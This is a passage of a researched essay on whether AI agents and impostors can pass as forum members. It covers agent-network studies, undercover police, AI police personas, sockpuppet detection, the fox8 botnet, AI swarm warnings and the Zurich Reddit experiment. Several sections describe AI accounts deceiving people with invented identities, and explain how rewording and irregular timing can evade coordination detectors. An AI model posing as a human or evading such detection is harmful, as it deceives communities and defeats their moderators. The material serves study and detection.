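By contrast, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the same network did converge on local norms. In 130 of 189 forums, a language model judged that at least one group of similar posts followed a clear convention. Agents also objected when posts for trading a digital token flooded the network. Of the 886 posts in other forums that discussed this spam, 305 were complaints, including some from forums it had not reached. After an agent's most popular post, its posts moved further from its stated personality.

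None of this shows that agents learned norms from one another. Many agents running on similar models with similar instructions would produce recurring kinds of post even if they never read each other's. The token posts, which made up 57% of all posts in the data, followed a fixed format by design. Training alone could make a model complain about spam. An agent can also move away from its stated personality without becoming more like the agents around it.

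The agents may also have had little chance to learn from replies. Feng and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of posts received no comments and that replies to replies were rare. A newcomer who breaks a norm on a busy human forum can expect someone to point it out.

It is unclear how much the agents could remember. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* describes them as having no explicit memory of their past, so each post depends on fixed instructions and the current thread, but Li, Li and Zhou list agent-level memory as one of the network's features. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people wrote the files that governed their agents' behaviour, including one for personality and another named for memory. Some agents probably kept useful notes and others did not. An agent that could store nothing between posts could not have adapted gradually, however capable its model was.

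People may have written some of the posts attributed to agents on Moltbook. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent on the network. The Moltbook studies therefore describe a mixture of models, their owners' instructions and an unknown amount of human writing. They are weak evidence of how one carefully run agent would behave among people, who would answer it, correct it and give it human posts to learn from.

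### Training cut-offs and recent threads

A language model's training text ends at a date called its training cut-off, so the model learns nothing from training about later jokes, feuds or changes of etiquette. This may give communities an advantage, since on this argument an AI account should sound like a member who left the forum a year ago. Collins's fluency in physics decayed in a similar way once he spent less time with physicists.

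Tests of new words give the argument some support. *KoNeoBench* had nine models define Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2020 and 2024, and the models generally did worse on the newer ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest, averaging 7.5 out of 10. But most of the models came out after most of the words, so the researchers conclude that training cut-offs cannot explain all of the low scores. New words are also rare, and a model that has seen a word only a few times may not have learned it.

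The same is true of shared jokes and clips. *AVMeme Exam* (2026) tested models on well-known sounds and videos and found that the models did best on material from between 1980 and 2000. They did worse on clips from after 2020, as the cut-off argument predicts, but they also did worse on clips from before 1980, which the argument doesn't predict. The paper suggests this may be because people online have copied and discussed material from the middle period more.

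For most communities, the small amount of training data about them is a bigger obstacle than its age. The habits of a forum with 300 members make up a tiny part of a model's training data, even if those habits are twenty years old. A newer model may therefore also have learned little about them.

As with new slang, though, an AI agent can catch up by reading the forum's recent threads before it writes. In *KoNeoBench*, one sentence showing how people used a word raised the models' average score for defining it from 5.9 to 7.2, and GPT-5.4's from 7.5 to 8.7. The example also narrowed the gap in scores between older and newer words. The test excluded expressions that only one group uses, so its results are only indirect evidence about forum slang.

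The study of slang in Reddit groups comes closer. Its researchers wanted to know whether a program could do their labelling, so they gave small, freely available models a real comment, the comments before it and a definition from the group's glossary. The models had to decide whether the writer had used the term in the group's sense. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, had an F1 score of 0.93 on this task, and 0.84 when it had to search the whole glossary for every term that applied. Larger models can presumably follow a group's slang at least as well when given a glossary.

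But understanding a group is only part of passing as a member. The models in both word tests read examples but did not have to write as members. The models in CARE wrote as members but had no threads to read. The agents on Moltbook had threads to read, but they were mostly interacting with other agents. The reply to the cut-off argument is therefore strong for new words but unproven for reactions.

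Recent threads also contain little evidence of some norms. If members never mention a former moderator, or never ask a certain member about his divorce, an agent reading their threads has little to indicate that these subjects are off limits. Moderators on many forums also delete posts that go too far, so the agent can't see the mistakes that other members learned from. Human newcomers have the same difficulty, and members usually forgive their first offence.

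The timing of a reaction may be more revealing. The first people to respond to something unexpected have no replies to imitate, while someone who posts an hour later can see whether the group is laughing. An account that reacts well only after others have responded therefore gives less evidence of belonging than one that reacts well at the start, though cautious people also wait.

Over several years, an agent might even keep up with a group's language too well. Many of the beer drinkers stopped adopting new terms. An agent that reread the latest threads before every post would have no reason to stop, so its language could stay current long after members who joined in the same month had settled into theirs. Members might not notice, though, because an old-timer who has kept up with the slang is more likely to seem enthusiastic than suspicious.

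## Undercover agents and how groups expose them

An undercover agent can learn a group's slang and jokes by attending every week. It is harder to keep an invented life story consistent for months or years, under questioning from people who compare what he tells them. If he tells one member that he grew up with two brothers and a year later lets another think he was an only child, he cannot know whether those two will ever talk about him.

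An undercover agent has to remember what he made up about his past, whom he told, and what should follow from it. If he invents a brother, for example, he has to keep track of the brother's birthdays, jobs and perhaps a wedding. This takes much more effort than remembering a real life, as a genuine member does, and the effort grows the longer he stays. But real members also forget dates and embellish their stories, so a single contradiction is weak evidence that someone is an agent.

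### Drug dealers and unfamiliar buyers

People who break the law for a living have strong reasons to look for undercover agents. In the early 1990s, the criminologist Bruce Jacobs interviewed street-level drug dealers about how they decided whether a buyer was an undercover police officer. They included 40 active crack dealers in a medium-sized metropolitan area in the American Midwest.

The dealers described two main kinds of clue. One was a break in a familiar pattern, such as a regular customer turning up with a stranger. The other was a buyer who didn't look or act as dealers expected a drug user to. Recognizing either clue depends on knowing what is normal, so a new dealer could make little use of them.

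Jacobs recorded what dealers believed gave officers away, but he did not measure how often they were right. The dealers could hardly have known either, because a dealer who turns a stranger away seldom learns who the stranger was. Dealers who had sold to an undercover officer were also more likely to be in jail than available for an interview, so the ones he met may have been good judges of buyers or just lucky.

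Dealers also have good reason to refuse many harmless strangers, because turning away a genuine customer loses them one sale, while selling to an undercover officer may send them to prison for years. A protest group that treated newcomers this way would soon have no new members.

### British officers in protest groups

From 1968 to 2011, two British police units sent officers to live as activists, often for years. The officers spied on more than 1,000 groups, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 26 Feb 2026* (2026). Activists and journalists exposed some of the officers, as did women whom officers had deceived into relationships. In 2015 the government announced the Undercover Policing Inquiry. It is unlikely to finish before 2028, according to Brian, in *Documenting Spycops*.

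In the 1970s, an undercover officer named Richard Clark, who had taken the identity of a dead child, tried to get close to Big Flame, a socialist group. Its members confronted him with the child's birth and death certificates. His unit told the story as a warning for decades, according to a closing statement that lawyers for people affected by the spying made to the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023).

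The warning did not end the practice. At least 42 officers took names, birth dates or other details from dead children. Anyone who looked up such a name would find a real birth certificate, so a quick check made the officer seem more genuine. Only someone who also searched the death records would find that the child had died.

Helen Steel, an environmental campaigner, searched public records after the man she lived with disappeared in 1992. He had called himself John Barker and told her that his parents were dead. She found a record of a John Barker who had died at eight. Her partner was a police officer named John Dines.

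Statewatch (2025) recounts that Mark Kennedy spent seven years in the environmental movement as "Mark Stone" until activists exposed him in 2010. On holiday in Italy, his girlfriend of six years had found a passport with his photo and another name. The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* adds that he had two children she knew nothing about. An officer with a family elsewhere has to visit them sometimes, and his cover story has to account for each absence.

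Speech did not give away any of these three men, who were Britons spying on other Britons and had years to learn how activists talked. A missing family or an unexplained absence could make people curious, but they needed a document to confirm that a man was not who he claimed to be.

These cases probably make documents seem more important than they are, though. A death certificate is proof that a journalist or an inquiry can use decades later, but if a group quietly dropped a newcomer because he talked like a policeman, nobody may ever have confirmed that he was one. The cases of exposed officers also don't show what would have caught the officers nobody suspected.

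Friends in the Individual Turing Test usually recognised a volunteer's real answers because they already knew the volunteer and could compare the imitation with the real person. Kennedy was able to fool his girlfriend of six years, who had only ever known him as Mark Stone and had no earlier version of him for comparison. Forum members also lack an earlier version for comparison when an impostor joins as a new person.

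Relationships could also make an officer's story more believable, whatever his motive for starting them, because a partner who believed the story could vouch for him sincerely. Carlo Soracchi, who infiltrated socialist and antifascist groups in London, deceived Donna McLean into a relationship. He told the inquiry that she had not belonged to any group he was spying on and had given him "a bit of solace", according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance.

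### Taking over someone else's account

An undercover agent online may have little to offer but text. In Britain, police who discover online abuse can move the child to safety and then get authority for an officer to take over the child's conversations to catch the offender. The officer has to pass as that specific child to an offender who has talked to the child before.

Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod are forensic linguists who helped train officers for this work. Their *Assuming Identities Online* (2016) describes an experiment in which 12 undergraduates, 12 postgraduates in forensic linguistics and 12 trainee officers worked in groups of three. One member chatted with another, the judge, by instant message. At some point the third member took over the keyboard and tried to carry on in the same style. The judge knew a switch would come and had to say when it happened.

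Each group went through three levels of preparation. In the first, the impersonator had seen none of the other person's chats. In the second, he watched over that person's shoulder before taking over. In the third, he had about a week to study logs of their earlier conversations.

Impersonators without training in linguistics mostly copied spelling, capital letters, abbreviations and punctuation. They tended to miss how the person they were impersonating behaved in conversation, such as how she changed or avoided subjects. The postgraduates' preparation covered both.

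Judges also noticed surface mistakes first, but they picked up on conversational rhythm too. Of the undergraduates' judgements, 69% mentioned timing or message length. The paper covers only the method and first impressions; Grant and MacLeod report the judges' accuracy in a later book, *Language and Online Identities*. The 69% therefore measures what judges relied on, which may differ from what helped them. The judges were also watching for a switch, which few people do in an ordinary chat.

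A second study, *Linguistic levels of identity assumption in undercover online operations* (MacLeod and Grant, 2017), compared trainee officers before a short course on language and three months after it. The trainees read the earlier messages of a teenage girl from a closed case, then played her in practice chats with experienced officers.

Before the course, the trainees wrote the way they imagined teenagers write. The girl had never typed "lol", but five of the seven trainees did. She dropped the final "g" from words ending in "-ing" 18% of the time, while they dropped it almost 90% of the time. Poor imitations of dialect often exaggerate real features in this way. The course helped with "lol", which then appeared only once, but the trainees still dropped the "g" almost 70% of the time.

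Before training, the trainees also neglected the girl's usual mix of statements, questions and requests, and the subjects she tended to raise. Part of the difficulty was that officers need information, so some asked long runs of questions that sounded more like an interview than like her. Some kept doing this after the course.

After the trainees took the course, the experienced officers raised fewer doubts about their language. Most of the remaining doubts were about contradictory facts or changes in behaviour, such as slower typing. However, there were only six conversations before the course and six after it, and there was no untrained comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from repeating the exercise. The experienced officers also knew they were talking to trainees, so their doubts are only a rough guide to what a real suspect would notice.

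### Real members taken for agents

Most signs of an undercover agent also fit some genuine members. Many activists are estranged from their families, don't talk about their jobs or disappear for a month. Clark's death certificate was strong evidence because a genuine member would not have one.

Even documents can mislead a group, because they can be forged. In 1964 the FBI forged an informer's report in the handwriting of William Albertson, a senior Communist Party official in New York, and planted it where another member would find it. Albertson had never been an informer, but the party expelled him. The FBI wanted this because a false accusation could remove a capable organiser without an arrest or trial. In 1989 the government paid his widow $170,000 to settle her lawsuit.

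Suspicion can also be deadly. Anna Mae Aquash was a Mi'kmaq activist in the American Indian Movement. Some members came to believe she was informing for the FBI. She was shot dead in December 1975. Juries later convicted two men over the killing, and prosecutors argued the rumour was the motive. The FBI has denied she was an informant.

Fearon's model assumes that an investigation always clears a genuine member, but Albertson's case shows that this assumption can fail badly. He denied the accusation, but so would a real informer, and a group that has already decided someone is guilty may treat a convincing denial as a sign of training. Members who know that evidence can be planted have reason to ask who gains from an accusation before they act on it. Members who accuse one another of being AI face a similar problem, usually with milder consequences.

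### AI personas for police

Police departments can now buy AI agents that pose as real people. In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for a product called Overwatch. Its maker, the New York company Massive Blue, advertises "lifelike virtual agents" that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The intended targets include suspected traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists.

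Pinal County in Arizona signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, which relies on the same investigation that Wired published. The company's examples include a 14-year-old boy, an escort and a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks the Sanaani dialect of Arabic. A persona like the last one would have to convince native speakers of that dialect, and the published accounts contain no evidence that anyone tested it on them.

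Massive Blue also has not shown results. As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrests from the product. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* (2025) reports that Pinal County spent nearly half a million dollars and that its sheriff had no arrests to show after six months. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans* notes that Massive Blue's co-founder would not say whether the product had led to any arrests. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) still described a company offering such personas to departments across the country.

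A lack of arrests does not mean that people saw through the personas, because the product also collects intelligence and a persona could fool a group for months without leading to a charge. But the company has published no evidence that any group accepted one as a member, so its description of them as "lifelike" remains a sales claim.

In more recent cases, police have used AI for pictures while officers handled the conversations. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, October 2026) reported the arrest of a man who allegedly tried to meet someone he took for a 15-year-old boy. Its subtitle calls the boy an "AI persona", but the police affidavit describes an officer who set up the account with an AI-generated photo and wrote the messages herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). *Conn. Police Use AI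 to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that Connecticut police use AI to make undercover officers look younger. Neither case is evidence that a language model can keep up a false identity by itself.

### Old and new clues

Most of the clues that exposed the British officers would be missing with an AI agent. It has no passport in its real name and no children to visit, and it won't get lonely and start a relationship that leads someone to search public records. If a forum's members use pseudonyms, there may be no name to look up. An AI-generated face doesn't belong to a real person who might see it and complain.

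However, an AI agent cannot meet activists in person or live alongside them for years, as the British officers did, unless a person stands in for it. Any group that regularly meets face to face would soon have reason to question a member who never attends. Absence is much weaker evidence on a forum, where many genuine members never meet anyone because of distance, illness or shyness.

An AI agent also has no life of its own to draw on, so it has to invent its whole story. An officer can describe his real school or first job and change only the names, which keeps much of his story consistent without effort. An AI agent that can consult a full record of what it has said may be more consistent than a tired officer, but without that record it may contradict itself within weeks.

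No published study seems to have tested how well an AI agent keeps one life story consistent for months among people who compare what it has told them. The Finnish Imitation Games are little help here, since each was a single conversation.

The trainee officers' trouble with questions may carry over to AI agents. An agent's operator wants something from the group, such as names, plans or a change of opinion. If the agent keeps steering conversations towards that goal, members may notice the pattern even when every message sounds right. Nosy members and people who joined to sell something also steer conversations towards what they want.

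An operator who runs many personas also risks repeating details across them. With 50 personas, the operator has to keep 50 life stories distinct, and members who compare notes may notice that two personas have described the same brother.

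## Sockpuppets and the traces of a shared operator

Sockpuppet accounts can each seem genuine alone but look suspicious side by side, as two personas do when they describe the same brother. Suppose a regular on an aquarium forum sells filters and uses a second account to praise them. He has kept fish for twenty years, so he knows the slang, the jokes and what goes wrong in a new tank, whichever account he uses. Tests of whether someone is an insider won't catch him, because he is one. To find out whether one person runs both accounts, the other members have to compare them.

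### Commenters who agreed with themselves

In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) looked for sockpuppets in the comment sections of nine sites, including CNN, Breitbart and the entertainment site A.V. Club. Disqus, which hosted the comments, gave them records of 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts. Each post's record included an anonymised IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection.

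Nobody had a list of the real sockpuppets, so the researchers wrote a rule to identify them. Two accounts counted as a pair if, in at least three discussions, they had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. The researchers first removed the most heavily used IP addresses, since a company may share one. The rule identified 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

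Some of these pairs may have been couples who discussed the same baseball article from the same home. But the email addresses of paired accounts were much more alike than those of random accounts, and the rule had not used email addresses. This suggests that the rule mostly worked, although couples may also have similar addresses because they often share a surname.

Kumar and colleagues counted anyone with two accounts as a sockpuppeteer, whether or not they hid it. The display names were clearly different in 947 groups of accounts but nearly identical in another 403, where they would fool few people.

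Sockpuppets wrote almost like everyone else. The word "I" made up 7.6% of their words, compared with 7.4% for ordinary users who had posted about as much in the same discussions, a difference too small for a reader to notice. But two accounts run by the same operator wrote more like each other than like an ordinary user, and they behaved very differently from two unconnected accounts.

| | Sockpuppet pairs | Random pairs of ordinary users |
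|---|---|---|
| Comment threads in which both took part | 6.57 | 0.33 |
| Times both posted in a discussion within 15 minutes | 7.8 | 4.28 |
| Votes for or against each other's posts | 9.35 | 0.40 |

In one exchange, an account called a blog possibly the best it had ever read. A second account thanked it and complained about Marvel fans, and an ordinary user told them to "quit talking to yourself". Only about 30% of sockpuppets openly supported their partner like this, while 60% stayed neutral and 10% argued against it. Some of those that argued against their partner made arguments that were easy to refute, perhaps to make the other side look foolish.

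The researchers then trained classifiers to detect whether a single account was a sockpuppet, with an AUC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 when the task was to identify which of two accounts was the partner of a known sockpuppet.

The second figure overstates how well the method works. Measures of activity alone reached 0.86, and one of them was how often two accounts commented in the same threads. The labelling rule already required the accounts to comment together, so the classifier's score partly reflected that rule. The data also left out any operator whose accounts never commented in the same discussion.

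Even a very good test of whether two accounts share an operator would produce too many false matches if it were run on a whole site. A.V. Club had 37,332 users, who make about 697 million possible pairs. A test that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce nearly 700 false matches there, while Kumar and colleagues found only 90 groups of sockpuppets. Comparing accounts works much better when somebody already suspects a particular one.

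### How Wikipedia investigates

A Wikipedia investigation starts when an editor who suspects that one person runs several accounts opens a case and argues it before an administrator. The evidence may include similar edits to the same article at about the same time, or a shared way of writing. Technical logs can help if doubt remains, but *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) explains that only a few trusted administrators, called checkusers, may look at IP addresses. When the administrator finds an account guilty, Wikipedia blocks it and archives the case. A second account is not an offence in itself, and some editors keep one for safety when they work on politically dangerous articles.

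Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tried to automate part of this work. They collected 23,610 past investigations and trained a model using only page titles and the short summaries that editors attach to their changes. In each case, the model learned from one sockpuppet's edits, then had to distinguish the edits of that account's partners from those other people had made to the same articles in the same period.

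A single account rarely leaves enough summaries to train a model from scratch, so the researchers used meta-learning, in which a model trains on thousands of old cases until it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. This training raised the model's AUC from 0.68 to 0.79. On average, it found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits, and 69% of the edits it flagged were theirs.

About three in ten flagged edits came from innocent editors in a test where sockpuppets made roughly a third of all edits. Sockpuppets make a far smaller share of edits on most real articles, so innocent editors would account for more of the flagged edits there. The model did worst when sockpuppets left the edit summary blank or just named the section they had changed, because many genuine editors do that too.

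Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their model cannot replace human investigators, though it could add evidence to an open case or suggest where to look. They also warn that it might link accounts that someone keeps separate for safety. The model was trained only on confirmed cases, which exclude the sockpuppets that Wikipedia's editors missed. False accusations are also hard to count, because Wikipedia does not archive the cases of falsely accused editors together.

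### Writing style as evidence

Looking for one writer behind two accounts is a form of authorship analysis, which forensic linguists also use in criminal cases. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise, then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he added them to the emails. As Zeng and Nini recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), linguists found that she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

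Someone who writes for two accounts by hand has trouble hiding that they share an author, because he doesn't know all of his own writing habits. If a language model writes the posts, most of those habits disappear. How much this weakens authorship analysis depends on whether the operator wants to sound like a particular person or just unlike himself.

Imitating a particular person's writing is hard for a language model. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages and tweets and had it rewrite other texts in their style. Programs that check authorship still rejected the imitations. Some rejected them more reliably than they rejected texts by other people, partly because the model's vocabulary was more varied. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude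 Opus, could imitate the styles of 100 Amazon reviewers. Most failed, and Gemini 3 Pro, which seemed to do best, had copied many sentences and phrases from the sample reviews.

A sockpuppet's operator has an easier task than someone imitating a particular person, since the second account can sound like anyone except the first. Gupta and Ishihara cite attacks that used openly available models and were more elaborate than simple prompting. These attacks hid the real author from authorship-checking programs in up to 92% of cases and passed a text off as a particular person's in up to 78%. The failures of simple prompting therefore do not show what a determined operator could achieve.

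A model's writing also has patterns of its own. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes models that wrote encyclopedia articles under different political personas. The personas changed which people the articles mentioned, but the models used small words such as "the" and "of" at nearly the same rates across personas. The similarity was 0.96 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Most English prose uses these words at fairly similar rates, so the figure means little without a comparison between different writers.

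Even a perfect match in style would identify the model and not the person using it. Two nurses who have never met may both ask ChatGPT to tidy their posts and end up sounding like one writer. Similarities and differences in style have therefore become weaker evidence of whether two accounts share an operator.

### Timing, targets and equipment

If an operator wants to sell filters, his accounts will keep posting in threads about filters, no matter how different their writing styles are. *An Army of Me* found its strongest evidence in this kind of behaviour.

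Language models can remove some of the traces that link sockpuppets to a shared operator. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), most methods for finding coordinated accounts look for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or posts at almost the same moment. A model can reword every message or translate it into another language, which leaves no copied text to find. But rewording a post does not change when it appears or which threads the account chooses.

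*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared classifiers based on the text of an account's posts with classifiers based on its behaviour. It covered 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The behavioural classifiers used only what the account did, such as starting a thread or replying, and what response it got. With full histories, the best behavioural classifier had an F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for text.

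The gap was much wider when the classifiers saw only an account's first three actions. Those using behaviour scored 91.4%, and those using text scored 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began with several new threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers usually began with a reply. The Russian accounts were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute, and more than three times as likely to go silent for over three days.

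But all 99 accounts belonged to one organisation, and the data end in 2018. Eighteen of the accounts already behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest. People ran many of the accounts, whereas an AI agent has no working day, so the timing of its activity could be quite different.

Coordination may also have become narrower. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compares posts from 2016 with posts from 2024. In 2016, bursts of simultaneous posts covered unrelated subjects, which is typical of simple bots. By 2024 those bursts had nearly vanished, but within a single storyline 62.5% of posts appeared at the same time as another. A detector that searched only for the old pattern would have found almost no coordination in 2024. The new pattern is harder to interpret because unconnected people also post at the same time when they react to the same news.

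Accounts run by the same operator may share an IP address, stolen photos or a website, as well as habits. Platforms see far more of these traces than moderators do, which may help explain why Reddit's spam filters caught some of the University of Zurich's accounts on r/ChangeMyView.

The company that makes the model may see one customer asking for comments in several voices, which no platform can see. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who asked in Russian for comments to post on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. But a company may see only part of an operator's activity, because operators can switch companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use different models at different stages of their work.

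In another case, OpenAI found that an X account from one operation had posted images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared, but said this was not enough to establish a connection.

### The fox8 botnet

A botnet is a group of automated accounts under one operator. Fox8 was an early botnet that used a language model to write its posts. ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with a stock sentence that included the words "as an AI language model", and some bots posted the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched about seven months of Twitter posts for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it.

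In a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of them. Two of the sites were registered on one day in February 2023 and the third on the next, and all three shared an IP address.

The accounts promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen selfies. On average, each followed about 13 others in the group, and the numbers varied much less than they do among real users. Any two of the accounts were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted about AI.

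The fox8 accounts were very hard to detect individually. Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation, rated nearly all of them as human, and GPTZero did no better on their posts. An OpenAI detector looked promising on a test set that was half fox8 accounts, so Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random accounts. It labelled 815 of them as bots, but when the researchers checked the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to ordinary phrases such as "thank you".

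Yang and Menczer found fox8 because its operator was careless, as they acknowledge. Their search would have missed an operator who filtered out refusals or whose model never refused. The same selection bias affects the cases of the exposed police officers and the evidence about what fox8's operator asked for. About 81% of the posts that revealed the model were refusals to write something harmful or hateful, but ChatGPT was most likely to refuse such requests. Most of the operator's requests may have been for harmless posts, such as cheerful remarks about Bitcoin.

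The researchers used the shared links to choose the accounts, so those links are weaker evidence of a single operator than they would otherwise be. The accounts also follow one another, which is better evidence because the researchers did not select for it.

### Warnings about AI swarms

The fox8 accounts seemed to follow fixed rules and used ChatGPT only to write their text. Menczer and 21 other researchers later warned about more capable successors in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

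Agents in a swarm could seriously weaken detectors that look for accounts too alike to be independent. They could use each community's slang, post at irregular times, and even learn to copy the pattern of a real grassroots campaign. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend that platforms monitor for unlikely coordination, mainly because it would make large operations more expensive and easier to discover. They also favour stronger proof that a person is behind an account, but warn that this would not solve the whole problem.

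Much of this is a forecast. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) judged that the parts of a swarm, such as memory, adaptive planning and consistent personas, were emerging, but that nobody had yet proved that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use.

The known cases fit that judgement. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an operation that invented personas living in the United States, some of them Chinese immigrants, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This is a step towards a swarm, but people still gave the orders and wrote the work reports. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude for office work, drafting the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

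A swarm as capable as the warning describes would be hard to find, so the lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that none exists. AI companies can catch operators who use their services, but they cannot see what people do with openly available models on their own computers. Still, the possibility of an undetected swarm should not count as evidence of how well swarms hide.

Having many accounts also doesn't guarantee influence. Schroeder and colleagues point out that during the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The Russian commenters OpenAI described also seem to have reached fairly small audiences. A swarm could do better, but not just by producing more comments. On a forum of 300 people, though, a dozen accounts might be enough to have influence.

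### People who look like bots

Comparison can also link unrelated accounts. In 2020 and 2021, accounts with names that played on "Anus_Fungi" spread across Reddit, posting comments that consisted of a single mushroom emoji. Their similar names, identical comments and overlapping favourite forums would have looked like strong evidence of a shared operator.

In *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, Graham and Carlon (2026) studied the mushroom accounts as an example of "botting", their term for repetitive posting by hand, by program or both. They describe it as an in-group joke. A new user could join in by making an account with the right sort of name and posting the emoji, so the accounts looked alike because people were copying them.

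The invasion was also smaller than it seemed. Of the 155 accounts the researchers identified, 83.2% had posted ten or fewer mushroom comments, according to a summary of *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*. The forum that received the most mushrooms was r/stopanusfungi, which supposedly existed to oppose them, and its members often upvoted them. The members cared much less about whether the accounts were bots than whether the joke was still funny.

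IP addresses might have shown how many people were involved, but outsiders can't see them, so the study cannot rule out that some of the accounts were automated or shared an owner. Memes and viral hashtags raise the same difficulty. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that they also make people act in step, usually because those people share a feeling or an identity. It cites evidence that AI agents, too, can spontaneously develop shared conventions when they interact. Two agents that behave alike may therefore have picked up the habit from each other, without having a common operator.

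### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X, formerly Twitter, began showing the country or region where each account was based. Users soon noticed that several popular accounts posing as American supporters of Donald Trump were labeled as being in places such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe. X drew the labels from technical data, so they could show what followers could not have learned from the posts.

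The label could also mislead. X cautioned that it might be inaccurate and that travel or a temporary move could affect it. An American teacher who takes a job in Lagos may get a Nigerian label without having lied about who she is. A virtual private network, which routes a connection through another place, can make a foreign account look American, or the reverse. Many people use one for privacy, and in some countries for safety.

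A shared country doesn't mean a shared operator either. If fifty accounts that claim to be Texan all have labels for Bangladesh, most of them are probably lying about Texas. But they could belong to fifty separate people who post about American politics for money, because X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue.

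## The undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, many of them under invented identities. Like the people who followed the fake Trump supporters on X, the forum's readers could judge the accounts only by what they posted. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI writing, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

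### How the experiment worked

People post an opinion on r/ChangeMyView and invite others to argue them out of it. A direct reply has to challenge at least part of the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

The researchers described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They skipped posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply.

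| Kind of reply | What the model worked from | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on older comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | | 3% |

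For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it was posted after a short random delay.

The researchers concluded that their comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, but that ratio may be too high. Over the whole experiment, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025). That is just under 8%, about half the average rate in the draft. The draft covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers had replied to by then, because they excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum. People who delete a post are probably less likely to have awarded a delta on it. If the human figure includes deleted posts,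 which the draft does not make clear, the comparison favours the AI. Even so, 8% would be well above the human rate of 3%.

The community-aligned replies came from a model that had learned the forum's style and unwritten norms. They did worst of the three types at winning deltas, so sounding like a regular did not help. However, the other replies had the advantage of coming from a mix of three large models, while these came only from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Sounding like a regular may still have made the comments harder to identify as AI, but the researchers did not measure this.

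### Invented lives

Many of the comments included personal backstories. 404 Media quoted comments from accounts claiming to be a male victim of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also lists a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans among the claimed identities.

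The statutory rape comment was long and rambling, with a "lol" and a smiley. It lacked the excessive formality and polish that people who had spotted AI threads in Bouleimen and colleagues' study complained about.

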